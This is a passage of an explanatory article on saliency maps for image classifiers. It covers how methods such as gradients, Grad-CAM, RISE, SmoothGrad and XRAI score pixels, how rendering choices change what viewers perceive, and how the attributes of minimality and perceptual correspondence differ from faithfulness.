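# How people perceive saliency maps: minimality and perceptual correspondence

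## How a saliency map is computed and displayed

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the map is usually a heat map laid over the photo. For a sentence, the parts are words, and the map colours some words more strongly than others. Researchers use these maps to check new models, and clinicians use them when weighing a model's reading of a scan. The conclusions they draw about the model depend on the arithmetic behind the map, how software draws it and how people see it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) complain in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* that perception has had less attention than the other two.

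A saliency method is the algorithm that produces a saliency map. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a framework for comparing these methods, explains that they usually take an input, a model and a target label, and give each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, an importance score for that label. Under perceptibility, it lists two attributes that concern the viewer. Minimality is roughly whether a map marks only the features it needs to, and perceptual correspondence is whether the signal people see matches the scores. Researchers also use "saliency" for predicting where people look in an image, the kind of task studied in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), but the maps described here concern what a model relied on.

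### Three ways to score pixels

An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into one score per class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the classifier ResNet50 a photo of several sheep, and its output included "cow" as well as "sheep". A saliency map is meant to show which pixels raised the score for "cow".

One answer is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked out for deep image classifiers. They start from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and so three derivatives.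 Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest magnitude:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $I_{ijk}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is the importance score of that pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map. The importance score measures how a tiny change to the pixel would affect the class score, which can be misleading. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an important feature may already have had its full effect on the class score, so the derivative with respect to that feature is close to zero. Gradient maps also tend to look noisy.

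Grad-CAM gives up pixel detail. A convolutional network, the type of image classifier then standard, holds at each layer a stack of small grids, or feature maps, and each grid records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, because they expect it to offer the best compromise between class-level content and spatial detail. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of each feature map $A^k$, average it over the grid to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per map, and add up the weighted maps:

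$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 numbers. On a photo 224 pixels wide, each cell would cover a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to image size by interpolation, which creates the soft, rounded blobs of a Grad-CAM picture. These curves are not present in the original 196 numbers. The method is still in everyday use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches it alongside the gradient map. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adapts it to vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches. The adapted method rearranges the patch values into a grid and enlarges that grid.

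Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. They hide part of the image, run the classifier again and see what happens to the score. In the simplest version, which *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) credits to Zeiler and Fergus, a grey patch covers one region after another. Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE uses random masks instead. It draws a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to image size, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the photo by it, which dims some regions and leaves others visible. The classifier scores the masked photo for "cow". After many masks, the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is an estimate of

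$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \,\right]$$

or, in words, the average "cow" score $f$ over those masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible in the image $I$. In the sheep photo the high scores fell on the one black sheep, which the classifier had taken for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that its training data held few black sheep.

RISE takes a lot of computing time. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, which means running the model 4,000 times for one map. A second run with new masks will produce a slightly different map.

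These methods produce different kinds of numbers. A gradient score is a rate of change, while a RISE score is an average output. A pixel with no influence therefore gets a RISE score equal to the average output over all masks, which is usually above zero. Because a score of 0.2 means different things in different methods, someone has to choose which scores to show as dark and which as bright.

### Rendering the scores

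Rendering includes every step that turns the scores into a visible picture. In an invented example, a map for "cow" on a photo of sheep has a row of four spots with these scores: 0.10 for grass, −0.40 for a white sheep, 0.20 for a fence and 1.00 for the black sheep. The lowest and highest scores in the whole map are −0.40 and 1.00.

The white sheep has a negative score because it counts against "cow". Software can show negative scores in a second colour, leave them out, or display their magnitude, which would make the white sheep the second most important thing in the row. Smilkov and colleagues found that magnitudes gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggest this may be because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are evidence of a ball. The sign is informative for handwritten digits,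 which are always white on black. Popular tools have different defaults. Captum, an open-source library from Meta, takes the absolute value by default, while Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* gives highlighting only positive scores as the default. Captum also adds up the three colour channels before taking the absolute value, so a pixel with +0.5 in red and −0.5 in green gets zero. Under Simonyan and colleagues' rule, the same pixel would get 0.5.

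Normalisation then brings the scores into the range from 0 to 1, commonly by mapping the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of saliency methods, does this to every map after taking absolute values, so that its metrics compare where the importance lies and ignore differences of scale. This is sensible for a benchmark but has a drawback for viewers, because every map then has a spot of maximum brightness, however small its original scores were. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one normalising value for a whole set of maps, so that maps with low scores look dimmer than maps with high scores.

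Most recipes also clip the highest scores, because a few pixels often score far above the rest, and if the brightest of them sets the scale, nearly everything else goes dark. Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile, while Captum sets to full brightness the top scores that together make up 2 per cent of the map's total. Low scores can be removed too. For brain scans, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values, smooths the map, scales it by its 99th percentile and then applies a threshold, also at the 99th percentile by default, which leaves about one location in a hundred visible. This threshold would make the map look sparse with almost any saliency method.

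The scores are then converted to colours. An unsigned scale gets steadily stronger from one end to the other, while a signed scale has a neutral middle with a different colour on either side. Signed scales are easy to get wrong. The toolkit Zennit's default scale runs from blue through white to red, and its *Visualizing Results* describes an option that maps the minimum score to 0 and the maximum to 1. With both applied to the sheep row, white falls at 0.30, halfway between −0.40 and 1.00, so the fence, which scored +0.20, turns faintly blue, the colour of evidence against a cow. Captum avoids this by fixing white at zero. The colours themselves have no agreed meaning. In a single figure of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for evidence in some panels and blue in others.

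Finally, the software puts the colours over the photo or beside it. Captum's overlay mode turns the photo grey and lays the heat map on top at half opacity, so each point the viewer sees mixes the score's colour with the photo underneath.

Two reasonable sets of choices can make the sheep row look different. Rendering A takes the absolute value of each score and divides by the largest one. Rendering B follows *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on saliency methods for vision transformers. It drops the negative scores, divides by the 99th percentile (suppose it is 0.20 in this map) and sets any value above 1 to 1.

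| | Grass | White sheep | Fence | Black sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "cow" | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Brightness in rendering A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Brightness in rendering B | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

From rendering A, a viewer would conclude that the classifier relied on the black sheep and, to a lesser degree, on the white one. From rendering B, the same viewer would conclude that the fence mattered as much as the black sheep and that the white sheep didn't matter at all. The scores support neither conclusion, because the fence has a fifth of the black sheep's score and the white sheep lowered the classifier's score for "cow".

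### The chain from model to viewer

A saliency method represents what the model relied on as scores, rendering turns the scores into a picture, and the viewer perceives and interprets the picture to reach a conclusion. Error can enter at each step. A gradient may miss the black sheep because the "cow" score has levelled off. A cap applied during rendering may make the fence bright. A viewer with an accurate picture may still misjudge which of two patches is brighter, or discount a bright patch of grass because people don't recognise cows by grass. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish an explanation's content, its visual encoding and how a person perceives the result.

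Faithfulness concerns only the first link, from the model to the scores. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing the interpretation is to people. They argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need one. They also argue against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users do better at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

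Tests of faithfulness work on the model directly. In Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test, a program blanks out pixels from most to least important, according to the map, and records how the probability of the class changes. A steep fall suggests that the map marks what the model was using. An older method checked whether the map agreed with an outline people had drawn around the object, but if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road under them, a faithful map marks the road and scores worse for it. Blanking out pixels can also mislead, because the altered image may contain new evidence. For example, the classifier may label an oval region revealed on a plain background as a balloon.

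No single test can establish whether a saliency method is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a counter-example will be found for every method, and want researchers to assess how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Boggust and colleagues note that methods commonly pass some tests and fail others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

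A map could do perfectly on the deletion test and still be displayed badly or misunderstood. The test uses only the order of the scores, so the sheep map would get the same result whether viewers saw rendering A or rendering B. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people may misunderstand even entirely faithful scores. When they showed people sentences with words coloured by importance, the length of a word also affected how important people thought it was to the model.

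## Why minimality and perceptual correspondence are separate attributes

*Saliency Cards* treats a lack of minimality and a lack of perceptual correspondence as different failures. A saliency map lacks minimality when it marks so much of an input that nobody can make sense of it. A map can also be clean and easy to read but still misleading, in which case it lacks perceptual correspondence.

The framework is named after the saliency card, a short standard form that describes how one saliency method works, which settings matter and how it performed on published tests. Boggust and colleagues based the form on a review of 25 papers about saliency methods and 33 evaluations of such methods. They chose ten attributes in three groups.

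| Group | What it concerns | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | How the method computes its scores | Determinism, hyperparameter dependence, model agnosticism, computational efficiency, semantic directness |
| Sensitivity | How the scores respond to the input, the labels and the model | Input sensitivity, label sensitivity, model sensitivity |
| Perceptibility | How a person perceives the map | Minimality, perceptual correspondence |

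A method is deterministic if two runs give the same map, and model agnostic if it works on any kind of model. Hyperparameter dependence is how much the map changes with settings the user has to choose. Semantic directness is how easily a user can understand what a score stands for.

*Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) described an earlier version with nine attributes. It did not include label sensitivity, and it grouped semantic directness under perceptibility. Moving semantic directness out left perceptibility with only the two attributes about what people see in the picture.

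Other researchers had proposed axioms that every saliency method should satisfy. Boggust and colleagues instead expect users to give up some of one attribute to get more of another, depending on the task. Users can make that trade between minimality and perceptual correspondence only if a map can have one without the other.

### The definitions and the case for two attributes

In *Saliency Cards*, minimality concerns how many unnecessary features receive a significant value in the map, while perceptual correspondence concerns whether the signal people perceive accurately reflects the importance of the features. Visual artefacts reduce a map's perceptual correspondence because they lead people to infer importance that isn't there.

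The 2023 definition of minimality added the word "unnecessary". The 2022 definition counted every feature with a significant value, so a map of a model that relied on a hundred features would always score worse than a map of a model that relied on two, even if both maps were correct. Under the 2023 definition, only features the model didn't need count against a map, so judging minimality strictly requires knowing which features the model needed. "Significant" also has no fixed threshold, and rendering can affect whether a viewer notices faint scores.

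Minimality concerns how much a map marks, while perceptual correspondence concerns whether people come away with a true impression. Clutter and misleading signals can also have different causes. Clutter often comes from methods that give nearly every pixel some importance, as the plain gradient can. Some methods are designed to reduce it, such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, with a penalty that keeps the number of important features down. A misleading signal can come from a setting unrelated to how much the map marks. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a blank "baseline" image to the real one, commonly uses black as its baseline. It then gives no importance to black pixels, including those of a fracture that appears as a black line on an X-ray, as fractures often do.

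When an image contains redundant evidence, even an ideal method may not be able to produce a map that is both minimal and perceived correctly. Suppose a classifier would answer "cow" on seeing either the black sheep's head or its legs alone, so that neither part is necessary. A map that marks just the head is about as minimal as it can be, but viewers would think the legs played no part. Marking the legs too would give viewers the right impression, but the map would then contain more than it strictly needs.

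In earlier work on how to display the scores, *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction between "graphical integrity" and "morphological clarity". Graphical integrity means that a feature with twice the score should look twice as bright. Morphological clarity means that the marked features have a clear form, without visual noise. They warned that pursuing clarity could make the picture less accurate, since a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise. They also expected different harms. People may start to ignore a cluttered display, while a display tuned to highlight what people already consider important can feed confirmation bias and hide the cases where the model reasons differently from them.

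The two attributes are not completely separate, though. If a map brightly marks a patch of grass that the model ignored, the map has both an unnecessary feature and a false signal. Enough clutter will also stop people from finding the features that matter. Boggust and colleagues left later research to establish which of their attributes are entangled. Maps that do well on one attribute and badly on the other are enough to support their argument, even if the attributes are not fully independent.

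### Four kinds of map

In an invented version of the earlier example, a classifier labels a photo of sheep "cow". It relies heavily on the black sheep and very slightly on the grass, and would give the same answer without the grass.

| | Viewers get the right impression | Viewers get the wrong impression |
|---|---|---|
| **Few features marked** | The black sheep is bright and everything else is dark. Viewers conclude that the sheep did nearly all the work. | A single smooth spot covers the fence. Viewers conclude that the classifier mistook the fence for part of a cow. |
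| **Many features marked** | The black sheep is bright and thousands of grass pixels glow faintly. Viewers conclude that the sheep mattered most and the grass a little. | Grass, fence and sheep all have the same bright speckle. Viewers conclude that the classifier used the whole scene evenly. |

The spot on the fence is the most dangerous of the four because nothing about it looks wrong, whereas speckle all over the picture gives the viewer a reason to distrust the map.

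Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of a tidy map that misleads. They used integrated gradients to score the pixels of a photo that an image classifier had labelled "fireboat", then displayed the positive scores as proportional brightness, with the highest at full brightness. The water jets on the left of the image stood out, but the boat and the jets on the right did not. The visible part amounted to roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held only 7.7 per cent of the total score. To show 80 per cent of the total, a picture of about a million pixels would typically need some 150,000 of them to be visible. Although every pixel had the correct brightness, a viewer would reasonably conclude that the classifier had relied on the left-hand jets, when most of the score lay in pixels too dark to see.

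A busy map can be better than a sparse one when the evidence is scattered. A retinal photograph from a patient with severe diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the eye, may have small haemorrhages all over it. If a classifier uses them, an accurate map has to mark them all over the image. Sundararajan and colleagues showed two ophthalmologists two renderings of the map for one such photograph. Both preferred the rendering that marked more, because the sparser one missed or underplayed the features they considered most important for the diagnosis. Their preference is evidence of what doctors want to see marked, which may differ from what the classifier used.

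### What nine users wanted

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, labelled U1 to U9, who ranged from computer scientists to a radiologist with no background in machine learning. The interviewers explained each attribute with a definition and an example. The radiologist, U9, saw only chest X-rays, while the others also saw everyday photographs, skin lesions and handwritten digits. The participants then said which attributes were essential for their own work and which mattered less.

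None of the nine participants rated both minimality and perceptual correspondence essential. Six gave the two attributes different ratings. The other three, U1, U2 and U7, rated them alike, so none of them needed a guarantee of either.

U8 works with long sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and considered minimality essential. A saliency map of such a sequence can mark far more positions than anyone could inspect. U4 wanted a map that shows every relevant feature, and so had little reason to favour a method that leaves some out for simplicity.

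U9 considered perceptual correspondence essential but did not want the cleanest possible map. Radiologists are used to seeing background noise in medical images, and they use it to judge how much to trust what they see. Boggust and colleagues reached the same conclusion after interviewing three radiologists, for about half an hour each, for the 2022 version. They reasoned that a map without any noise could suggest more certainty than the classifier's output deserves, so a less minimal method might give doctors a truer impression. On this view, the two attributes can conflict.

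The radiologists' habit probably does not carry over to gradient maps. Noise in an X-ray comes from the process that made the image, so a doctor can learn what it implies about a faint shadow. Speckle in a gradient map comes from the classifier's derivatives and does not necessarily increase when the classifier is less certain. A radiologist who trusts the map because its speckle seems to show uncertainty could therefore be misled.

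In MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, Boggust says that no two people in the study had the same priorities, even when they had the same role. This fits the idea that users need separate information about each attribute, since a single overall grade would hide the one they care about. The article counts eight participants, but the paper has nine.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common these preferences are. Boggust and colleagues recruited some of the participants through their own network, and one radiologist can't represent the whole field. Participants rated what they believed they needed after hearing a definition, so the ratings don't show that U8 would reach better conclusions with sparser maps or that U9 would make fewer mistakes with noisier ones.

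### The tests under each attribute

Boggust and colleagues sorted the 33 evaluations by attribute. They placed fifteen under input sensitivity and eight under model sensitivity, compared with three under minimality and five under perceptual correspondence.

The minimality tests are minimality, sparsity and visual sharpening. The first comes from work on sufficient input subsets, a method that looks for the fewest features the model needs to still give its answer. Sparsity compares a map's highest score with its average score. Visual sharpening refers to the comparisons Smilkov and colleagues used to show that SmoothGrad gives cleaner-looking gradient maps.

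Four of the five measures under perceptual correspondence depend on human marking. Localisation utility measures how well maps of medical scans pick out abnormalities marked by experts. Mean IoU measures the overlap between a map and a region drawn by a person. Plausibility, a test for language models, checks whether high scores fall on the words that people would expect to matter. The pointing game, also known as hit rate, checks whether the highest score falls on the right object. The fifth measure, luminosity calibration, instead compares the brightness of features with their effect on the model's output.

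The pointing game comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A program takes a photo and the name of an object in it, computes the map for that object and finds the single highest point. If this point lies on any instance of the object that annotators have marked, the program counts a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each kind of object,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

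and the final result is the average over all kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues extended the marked regions by 15 pixels, so that very coarse maps had a fair chance. They wanted to know how well different methods could locate objects in crowded scenes, and did not present the game as a test of what people perceive.

Region overlap takes the size and shape of the marked area into account. The program first turns the map into a region, for example by keeping every pixel above some threshold. It then divides the area that this region $A$ shares with the human-drawn region $B$ by the area that the two cover together:

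$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An IoU of 1 means that the regions coincide, and 0 means that they don't overlap. Suppose a classifier recognises a sheep by its head, the head makes up a tenth of the animal's area in the image, and the map marks exactly the head. The map is minimal and accurate, but its IoU with an outline of the whole sheep is only 0.1. Marking the entire sheep would raise it to 1. So a test listed under perceptual correspondence can lower a map's result for being minimal, which means it doesn't fully separate the two attributes. The pointing game avoids this problem because any point on the sheep counts as a hit.

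### An accurate map can fail these tests

A model may rely on a spurious feature, something that tends to accompany the object in the training photos but isn't part of it, as the car classifier partly relied on the road. Both tests then penalise a map that correctly shows this feature. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the map for a sink peaked on the faucet, which often appears with sinks. They counted this as a failure, along with a similar confusion of skis and ski poles. But if the classifier recognised sinks by their faucets, the map was right, despite a miss in the pointing game and an IoU close to zero.

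This matters most to people who use saliency maps to find out whether a model has learned the wrong thing. For them, a highlighted faucet is a useful finding. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) similarly distinguishes the pointing game, which checks areas that a human annotator considered salient, from its own "alteration game", which checks regions relevant to the classifier. The paper uses both. When a map does well in the alteration game and badly in the pointing game, the classifier may have found an effective shortcut that a person wouldn't choose.

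High scores are not always informative either, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. On one standard set of photos, Zhang and colleagues got 69.5 per cent accuracy by pointing at the centre of every image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established saliency method, reached 68.1 per cent on the same photos with one of the classifiers. On a set of more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre was only 27.7 per cent accurate, and every method did better. The problem persists in video. *READ* (2026) tested saliency methods on 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects, and found that a control map fixed on the centre still got substantial localisation scores, even though it depends on neither the clip nor the model.

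A medical study shows the difference between a saliency map locating an object and reflecting the model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one classifier in the ordinary way to distinguish three kinds of tumour, and another with an added objective that encouraged its Grad-CAM map to change to match the image when the image was cropped or flipped. They did not use the outlines in training.

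The additional objective raised accuracy in the pointing game from 27.24 to 36.02 per cent. The share of the total score that fell inside the tumour rose from 11.17 to 18.01 per cent. Three tests of faithfulness gave no such clear result:

| Test | Ordinary training | With the additional objective | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring pixels, most important first | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
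| Deleting pixels, most important first | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removing whole regions, most important first | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Results improved on one test, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third. The differences are about as small as the variation between the five groups of patients on which Akter and colleagues tested the classifiers. The study used only one dataset, one network design and one saliency method, so it is too narrow to show how often better localisation comes without better faithfulness, but it shows that researchers can't infer one from the other.

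The results for pituitary tumours are harder to interpret. Both classifiers identified more than 94 per cent of them correctly, yet the highest point of the map fell on the tumour less than 13 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers had predicted the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy. Grad-CAM may therefore have missed the evidence the classifiers used, or it may have correctly shown that they relied on evidence outside the tumour. The pointing game can't distinguish between these explanations because its score would be low in both cases.

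Some recent work still treats localisation as a sign of a good explanation. *CHiQPM* (2025), which presents an interpretable image classifier, reports that 83.4 per cent of the total saliency in its Grad-CAM maps fell on the bird in the photo, compared with 75.8 per cent for a standard model. It counts this as improved faithfulness because the bird can be considered the region responsible for the classification. But this assumes that the classifier relies on the bird, which the saliency map was supposed to help check. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) likewise takes a higher pointing-game result to indicate a more accurate explanation, but it assesses sparseness separately with the Gini index, a measure of how unequally the scores are spread over the pixels.

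### None of the tests asks a viewer

Perceptual correspondence is defined by what people perceive, but none of the five tests listed under it involves showing a map to someone and asking what they conclude. A program can run all five on the scores and human markings or the model's outputs. If people are involved at all, they annotate the original photo or scan, often before the saliency map exists.

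The map scored in the test may not even be the one a viewer would see. In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient maps before looking for the highest point, which slightly improved the results. A researcher who displayed the same maps without the blur would show people a different picture from the one that was scored.

Zhao and colleagues asked viewers to judge whether a map was well aligned with an object in the image. They expected automatic measures to agree with people in clear-cut cases. In ambiguous cases, the way the software displays a map may change people's judgement, and a measure that ignores the display can't account for this. Zhao and colleagues deliberately did not ask viewers what the model had relied on, because viewers' expectations about the model would have influenced their answers.

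Boggust and colleagues suggest that few researchers have measured perceptual correspondence because doing so requires user studies. To test it directly, researchers would need a model whose important features they already know, perhaps because they built it to depend on a particular mark in the image. They could show people the model's saliency maps, ask which features it used and check the answers against the known features. They could also test sparser versions of the maps to see whether minimality makes the answers more or less accurate.

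### Whose importance?

Under the definition of perceptual correspondence, the signal that people perceive should reflect "the feature importance", which could mean either the scores that the saliency method assigned or the features' real influence on the model.

If it means the scores, perceptual correspondence concerns only rendering and human vision. A method could produce completely wrong scores, and its map would still do well on perceptual correspondence as long as people read those scores correctly. This interpretation fits the attribute's name and its place under perceptibility, and it keeps the attribute separate from faithfulness.

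Boggust and colleagues' examples point the other way. In the 2022 version, the perceived signal was supposed to reflect "the model's confidence", so a model guessing at random should produce a map that looked random. They applied integrated gradients, with a black baseline, to a model with random weights. The map showed a recognisable pattern because the photo had near-black regions, and they warned that people might conclude that the model had learned something meaningful. A viewer who drew that conclusion would be reading the scores correctly but misjudging the model. The same version also lists, as a weakness of the plain gradient in perceptual correspondence, that it can hide important features whose effect has levelled off. Changing the colours would not fix that.

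However, if importance means real influence, a map can't have high perceptual correspondence unless the method is faithful. Perceptual correspondence then includes much of the broad idea of faithfulness that the framework was meant to split into parts. Failures also become hard to diagnose. When people wrongly believe that a classifier used the fence, the method may have given the fence a high score, the rendering may have exaggerated a low score, or people may have misjudged the brightness.

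Each case needs a different remedy, so it helps to measure the steps separately. Researchers can show people a map and have them estimate the scores behind it, which tests the rendering and the viewer. They can also compare the scores with the effect of changing the input, which tests the method. Luminosity calibration is close to the second comparison, and its result doesn't depend on anyone viewing the map.

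## Noisy gradient maps and attempts to make them minimal

A plain gradient map of a photograph often looks like static. In one example from Smilkov and colleagues (2017), the bright pixels in the map for "gazelle" only roughly match the parts of the photo that a person would pick out, and many look random. The speckle may be clutter, in which case removing it would make the map more minimal without making it a less accurate account of the classifier. Or the speckle may be accurate, because the classifier could rely on pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues left both possibilities open.

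One experiment gave some evidence that gradient maps contain clutter. Researchers changed a photo in tiny steps into a version that people could not tell from the original, and the classifier gave the right answer at every step. But the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel fluctuated sharply between steps. Maps made at different steps would therefore show that pixel differently, although the photo looked the same and the classifier's answer had not changed. Such fluctuations are unsurprising in networks built from ReLU units, because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero.

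### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over many images close to the original. A program adds random noise to every pixel, computes the gradient map of the noisy copy, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

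Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient map for class $c$, $n$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With enough copies, the result is the gradient of a smoothed function, $\tilde{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out. The map therefore describes a slightly blurred version of the classifier.

Users have to choose the noise level and the number of copies. Too little noise leaves the speckle in place, and too much makes the map lose the structure of the image. Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance at 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, or about 25 to 50 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, though the ideal level varied from image to image. More copies gave smoother maps, but they saw little change beyond 50. If the fluctuations are independent,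 50 copies shrink them to about a seventh of their size, and halving them again would take 200 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with noise of 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 copies.

The added noise can also create noise in the map. A white pixel is already at the top of its range, so about half of the noisy copies give it a value that no real photo could contain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62 per cent of the noise to such out-of-range values.

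Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad by looking at its maps because, they explained, there was no ground truth to measure a map against. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps more visually coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, meaning, for example, that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. They also checked whether the maps for two objects in the same photo, such as a monkey and a spoon, differed as they should.

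A method can do better on visual coherence by hiding a classifier's use of the background, so visual coherence can't show whether the speckle was clutter. The localisation tests have the same problem. Boggust and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad for making noisy methods more minimal, but warn that it may affect the other attributes too.

### Scoring regions instead of pixels

XRAI deals with speckle by scoring whole regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, start from integrated gradients, whose pixel scores they found unreliable one by one but more dependable when added up over an area. The method has four steps:

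1. A standard segmentation program divides the photo into regions of similar colour. It does this six times, from fine to coarse, so the regions overlap. XRAI ignores regions of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels to include their edges.
2. Integrated gradients scores every pixel twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one, so that neither dark nor bright pixels lose out.
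3. XRAI adds up the scores in each region, divides by the region's area and selects the region with the highest result.
4. It repeats the selection with the remaining regions until it has covered the image. The order of selection is the ranking of importance.

In the sheep photo, suppose the black sheep covers 400 pixels with a total score of 0.60, and the grass covers 3,000 pixels with a total of 0.03, because its positive and negative speckles nearly cancel out. The sheep scores 0.0015 per pixel and the grass 0.00001, so XRAI selects the sheep first, even if pixels on some blades of grass score higher than any pixel of the sheep.

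To test the ranking, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each photo, then sharpened it again starting with the most important parts, and recorded how quickly the classifier recovered its original answer. XRAI scored 0.720 with one classifier and 0.749 with another, where higher is better. Grad-CAM was close, at 0.703 and 0.760, while integrated gradients with the same two baselines scored 0.601 and 0.575.

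Part of the gap between XRAI and integrated gradients may arise because the test measures information by the compressed file size of the partly sharpened photo, not by the number of sharpened pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because counting pixels would penalise methods that mark connected regions, and they considered cluttered maps harder for people to read. They did not test whether people read XRAI maps correctly.

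*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) later showed users XRAI maps to explain why a model judged that an element on a phone screen looked tappable. The maps took practice to read. Text next to a button could be highlighted because it made the button look tappable, even though the text itself was not tappable. The paper also notes that regions may leave out important details.

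Regions can also mislead viewers because their outlines follow edges in the photo. A neat outline of a sheep comes from the segmentation program, but viewers could take it as a sign that the classifier had recognised the animal's shape. XRAI also averages over area, so a large region that is mostly irrelevant would rank low even if it contained a few decisive pixels. An XRAI map is minimal in the number of separate pieces, but it may mark many pixels that were not needed for the classification.

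### Keeping the fewest features

Sufficient input subsets take minimality more literally. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a small set of features that is enough on its own for the model to reach the same decision. If $f$ is the model's confidence and $\tau$ the threshold for the decision, a set $S$ is sufficient when

$$f(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the input with everything outside $S$ masked, usually by replacing it with the average value from the data. Ideally, no smaller part of $S$ would be sufficient.

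Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly masks whichever remaining feature it can mask with the smallest drop in confidence, until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order and stops when the confidence reaches the threshold.

In an invented example, a classifier has a confidence of 0.95 that a photo shows a cow, and the threshold is 0.70. The photo has four parts: the black sheep's head, its legs, the grass and the fence. Each row of the table gives the confidence left after masking one more part.

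| Parts still visible | Mask head | Mask legs | Mask grass | Mask fence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Fence |
| Head, legs, grass | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | – | Grass |
| Head, legs | 0.75 | 0.80 | – | – | Legs |

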